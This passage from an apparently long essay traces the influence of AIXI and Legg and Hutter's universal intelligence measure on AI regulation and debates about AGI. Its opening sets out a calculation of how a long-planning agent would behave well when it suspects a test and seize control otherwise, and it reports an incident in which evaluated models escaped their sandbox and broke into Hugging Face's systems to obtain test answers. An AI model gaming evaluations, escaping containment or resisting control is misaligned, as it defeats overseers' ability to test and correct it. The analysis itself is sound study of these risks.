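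A simple calculation shows why planning far ahead makes this worse. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per cycle by behaving well and would earn 1 per cycle after seizing control, and that it plans over 1,000 cycles. It thinks there is a probability $q$ that the opportunity is a test. In a test, its attempt would seem to succeed for one cycle, and then the testers would shut it down. Behaving well is worth 800, while an attempt is worth

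$$(1-q) \times 1000 + q \times 1.$$

The agent makes the attempt only if $q$, the probability it assigns to a test, is below about 20 per cent. Otherwise it behaves well and passes, just as a harmless agent would. An agent that plans only one cycle ahead compares 1 with 0.8 and always makes the attempt, because the shutdown comes too late to affect its choice, so a test would expose it. Planning further ahead makes an agent useful for long tasks, but it can also make the agent's good behaviour uninformative.

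The article's argument draws on Cohen's earlier work with Hutter but goes well beyond it. The 2022 paper was about agents that learn from rewards. In the article, Cohen and colleagues argue that any long-term planning agent has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, because people could stop it from reaching its goal. This broader claim does not need AIXI. Russell had argued for years that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. The theory is therefore a documented motivation for Cohen's part in the proposal, but his co-authors could have supported it on other grounds.

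The proposal also needs a threshold for capability, since it would outlaw only "sufficiently capable" agents. The universal intelligence measure might have helped set one, but it can't be computed. The article instead proposes controlling the resources needed to build such agents, which are easier to observe than intelligence. This approach is close to the computing thresholds already in use.

Events in 2026 support the worry about testing, but only partly support the claim that tests will miss dangerous tendencies. CSIS describes an incident, reported by OpenAI, in which models under evaluation escaped their closed test environment. They broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the solutions to a test of their hacking ability. As the theory predicts, the models attacked the process that scored them instead of doing the task. But people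 discovered the attack, whereas the article's most dangerous agent would have waited.

### Traces in later rules

The proposal could not have shaped the main text of the EU AI Act, because the European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and *Science* published the article on 5 April. The Act regulates models by their computing power and capabilities and does not prohibit long-term planning agents.

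California's SB 53 came later and includes some of the same concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and developers must report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. But the first version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, already required developers to be able to shut their models down, and it was introduced in February 2024, two months before the article appeared. SB 53 also relies on developers to assess their own models and publish their methods, which is far from a ban based on the view that such assessments cannot be trusted.

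The closest link is to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Bengio, a co-author of the *Science* article, chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models must always consider four risks, including loss of control, the danger discussed in the article. They must also take into account capabilities such as long-horizon planning. The connection is shared vocabulary at most, because Bengio had many other reasons for concern and no record connects this part of the code to the article, let alone to AIXI. The code also permits models that plan over long periods if their developers test them and keep the risks acceptable.

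The article by Cohen and colleagues has had a modest academic readership, with 32 Scopus citations listed on the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's research portal. *Position* cites Cohen on existential risk and continues the same discussion with its proposal to regulate agents according to what they do on their own.

Some writing about AI law outside official documents explicitly appeals to the theory. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (2015) presented AIXI and Legg and Hutter's definition as an answer to McCarthy's complaint that nobody could define intelligence without referring to people. Even the Forum did not go on to adopt the idea. Its 2017 paper on supply chains, which the Joint Research Centre included in its list, described AI as machines that "replicate the cognitive abilities of human beings".

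The search for the theory in official documents was narrow. It found neither Legg nor Hutter named in the contents or references of the centre's 2020 report, and neither those names nor "AIXI" in the transcript of Cohen and Osborne's evidence. It did not cover the drafting files of the EU Act and SB 53, responses to public consultations or the records of other parliaments, any of which may mention AIXI or "universal intelligence".

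## Has the theory changed how the public talks about AI?

People rarely mention AIXI by name in public debate about AI. But Legg also proposed the term that now dominates that debate, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), so some of the theory might have spread with the term.

### Where the word AGI came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, three years before Hutter introduced AIXI. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he warned that machines able to make weapons and run a war without people could set off an unstable arms race. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. The systems would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. His examples of such operations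 included running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle.

Legg arrived at the same phrase independently. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI in about 2002 and thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg, his former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the other options less. Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that existing systems were weak, and it already had another meaning in philosophy. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) credits the book and a series of conferences that began in 2006 with gradually spreading the term among researchers.

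Accounts differ on who coined "artificial general intelligence" and when. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, credits him alone and dates the term to 2001. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which the entrepreneur Peter Voss co-wrote, credits Goertzel, Legg and Voss together and gives 2002. Both dates are before Legg started his doctorate under Hutter and before the two published the universal intelligence measure. Legg already knew Solomonoff induction, so he may have had a universal learner in mind, but no record shows this. Goertzel liked the phrase partly because it recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

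The word and the theory therefore share a promoter, and the link between them rates "resemblance only".

### How the meaning changed

Burnell and colleagues quote the definition of AGI in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many others. Four of those show how much the term's meaning has changed.

| Year | Source | What counts as AGI |
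|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud's paper | Can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation |
| 2007 | Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Has some self-understanding and self-control, solves varied problems and learns to solve new ones |
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work |
| 2023 | OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, according to press reports | Can generate at least $100 billion in profits |

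The book's definition is the closest to Legg and Hutter's, because it requires success "in a variety of contexts". But it also requires self-understanding, which is not part of their formula. The charter and the contract define AGI in economic terms, which are also absent from the formula. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls the logic of the contract "straightforwardly commercial".

Physical tasks also dropped out of many definitions. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes a test by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling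 with it. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer. In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

Specialists are more likely to use the formal definition. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which Everitt and Hutter co-wrote, adopts Legg and Hutter's definition, arguing that it captures what matters for control. If two agents have conflicting goals, the one with the much higher score will usually get its way. But even Genewein and colleagues, who use the score as a scale, set AGI at the level of a median person.

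Burnell and colleagues recommend comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Their short history of AGI goes from Gubrud to Goertzel's book and then to Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI". It mentions neither AIXI nor the universal intelligence measure, although Legg could easily have added them. On its podcast page for *The road to AGI*, Legg's own company, DeepMind, introduces him as the man who coined the term "AGI".

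### Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller "Superintelligence" brought ideas close to AIXI to a much larger audience. In a box in the first chapter, Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, describes an ideal Bayesian agent. The agent starts by giving every possible world a probability, with higher probabilities for simpler worlds. Bostrom compares the probability to sand on a sheet of paper that has an area for each world. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent moves the sand from their areas to the areas that remain. A utility function scores each world, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

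This wording is close to AIXI's, and Bostrom suggests Kolmogorov complexity as one way to define simplicity. But his agent has a utility function instead of receiving rewards, and its programmers can build background knowledge into the prior. He presents the ideal as common to AI, philosophy, economics and statistics, and the box does not name AIXI. To explain why nobody can build such an agent, he imagines worlds that contain only a screen of a million pixels, each on or off. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such worlds, or about $10^{301{,}030}$, far too many for any computer to list. Bostrom could have put the whole box together from Solomonoff's work and decision theory, which would explain the vocabulary it shares with AIXI.

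A later box in Bostrom's bestseller is more directly connected to the theory. It sets out Daniel Dewey's value learner, whose formula is a modification of AIXI's. However, Bostrom tells readers who dislike formalism that they can skip it.

Public discussion of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* centred on topics other than AIXI. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Its best-known example, which Bostrom had introduced in 2003, is the paperclip maximizer, a machine that tries to fill the world with paperclips. The example illustrates his view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

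Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find a similar assumption in Legg and Hutter's definition, which also treats intelligence as a means to whatever goals an agent has. They call it the instrumentality thesis and relate it to utility theory and to David Hume, who wrote in the 18th century that reason ought to be the slave of the passions. Bostrom's ideas and the universal intelligence measure thus both come from a much older view of rationality. Bostrom also denied that a machine needs general intelligence to match or surpass people, so his book did not simply promote AGI.

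### LeCun, Hassabis and "universal intelligence"

In December 2025, a public argument was about the difference between "general" and "universal" intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had just left Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. He said humans are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through many moves. He also said they overrate the tasks they find intellectual, since computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

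Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and AI foundation models approximate such a system. He found it more telling that people invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than that they play it imperfectly.

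Hassabis's concession refers to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that if every possible problem is equally likely, no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases. Suppose a machine is given the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third. If all eight sequences are equally likely, the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first two were, so every method is right half the time.

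Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this result because it gives more weight to simple environments, so agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average. But preferring simple explanations is itself a kind of specialisation.

A rough count supports LeCun if "general" means able to do everything. There are $2^{100}$ black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, and $2^{2^{100}}$ ways to sort them into two groups. If a brain has $10^{14}$ synapses and each takes 32 bits to describe, it has at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ possible settings. Since $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$, far more than $3.2 \times 10^{15}$, one brain without outside help could perform only a tiny fraction of these sortings. Hassabis could fairly answer that nearly all of these sortings follow no pattern and that nobody would want to learn them.

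The two men's claims were mostly compatible, since LeCun was describing what brains do well and Hassabis what they could learn with unlimited resources. Goertzel had already conceded that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", though he thought some systems could be more general than others. LeCun was also right about how people use the term. At Davos a month later, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

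Hassabis has worked with Legg since 2010 and probably knew "universal intelligence" as a technical term, but his use of it doesn't fit the measure well. He apparently meant an ability to do everything without specialising, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure scores every agent, however specialised. His claim about learning anything computable comes closest to universal AI, but he applied it to general intelligence and appealed to Turing machines, which date from 1936. On this evidence, the exchange shares at most some vocabulary with the theory.

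### "Sparks" and the history of intelligence testing

The public argument about AGI has drawn more on psychology than on the universal intelligence measure. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and other Microsoft researchers argued in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI. They took their working definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 researchers, which described it as "a very general mental capability" that includes abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience.

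The Microsoft team discussed Legg and Hutter's definition but set it aside because they thought it excluded systems with no goals of their own, such as a brilliant oracle that only answers questions, and implied a universality or optimality that people lack. Neither objection is decisive. The measure can score an oracle because an environment can reward correct answers, and an agent can score highly without being optimal.

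*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that people largely agreed on what GPT-4 had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The universal intelligence measure did not settle this disagreement, and nobody could have computed GPT-4's score on it.

The team's choice of definition also attracted criticism. The blog post *The General Intelligence of Robots* (2024) points out that the definition came from a Wall Street Journal editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. The editorial defended the 1994 book "The Bell Curve" and its suggestion that average IQ differences between racial groups might be partly genetic, a view that mainstream scientists now regard as discredited.

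In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper on its website as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres trace much of the motivation for pursuing AGI to eugenics, the movement that sought to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children.

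Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* gives part of Gebru and Torres's evidence. Torres says that 20th-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the belief that technology should radically enhance people. Gebru says she found a direct link in Goertzel's 2007 book on AGI and his manifesto for cosmism, because he wanted AGI to lead to beings beyond the human. Goertzel's fondness for the g factor is separate evidence that intelligence testing influenced the choice of the word.

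The g factor is disputed. Psychologists infer it because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that this pattern could have many causes. For example, reading well might help a child learn mathematics, even if no single ability underlies both. They also review criticism that intelligence tests have been racist and ableist, and object to AI researchers who look for a g factor in machines without questioning the one in people.

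Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen considers delay deadly, yet both fall under the label. Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders see the assumptions such people share. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, themselves critics of AGI, likewise warn that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is. OpenAI's definition, for instance, refers to economic value, not g.

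These replies weaken the claim that one ideology explains the pursuit of AGI, but they do not refute Goertzel's own account of why he liked the word. The connection to universal AI is much weaker. Legg and Hutter included the 1994 statement in their collection of more than 70 definitions, but their formula contains no g factor or human test scores. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a more relevant objection to the formula. It takes goals as given, so it leaves out the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing and to refuse a bad one, which might also be part of intelligence.

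### AIXI in the news

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often news outlets mention AIXI compared with AGI. TIME's profile of Legg, The Decoder's report on LeCun and Hassabis, and Kahn's article from Davos do not mention the theory, though it might have come up in each. The TIME profile names Legg's thesis and Hutter, but explains AGI as AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. This is a tiny sample, and even if one in five such articles mentioned AIXI, three chosen at random would all omit it about half the time.

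A proper count would require searching the full text of a fixed set of outlets over several years. The search term would have to be "artificial general intelligence" rather than "AGI", which in American news often stands for adjusted gross income, a tax term.
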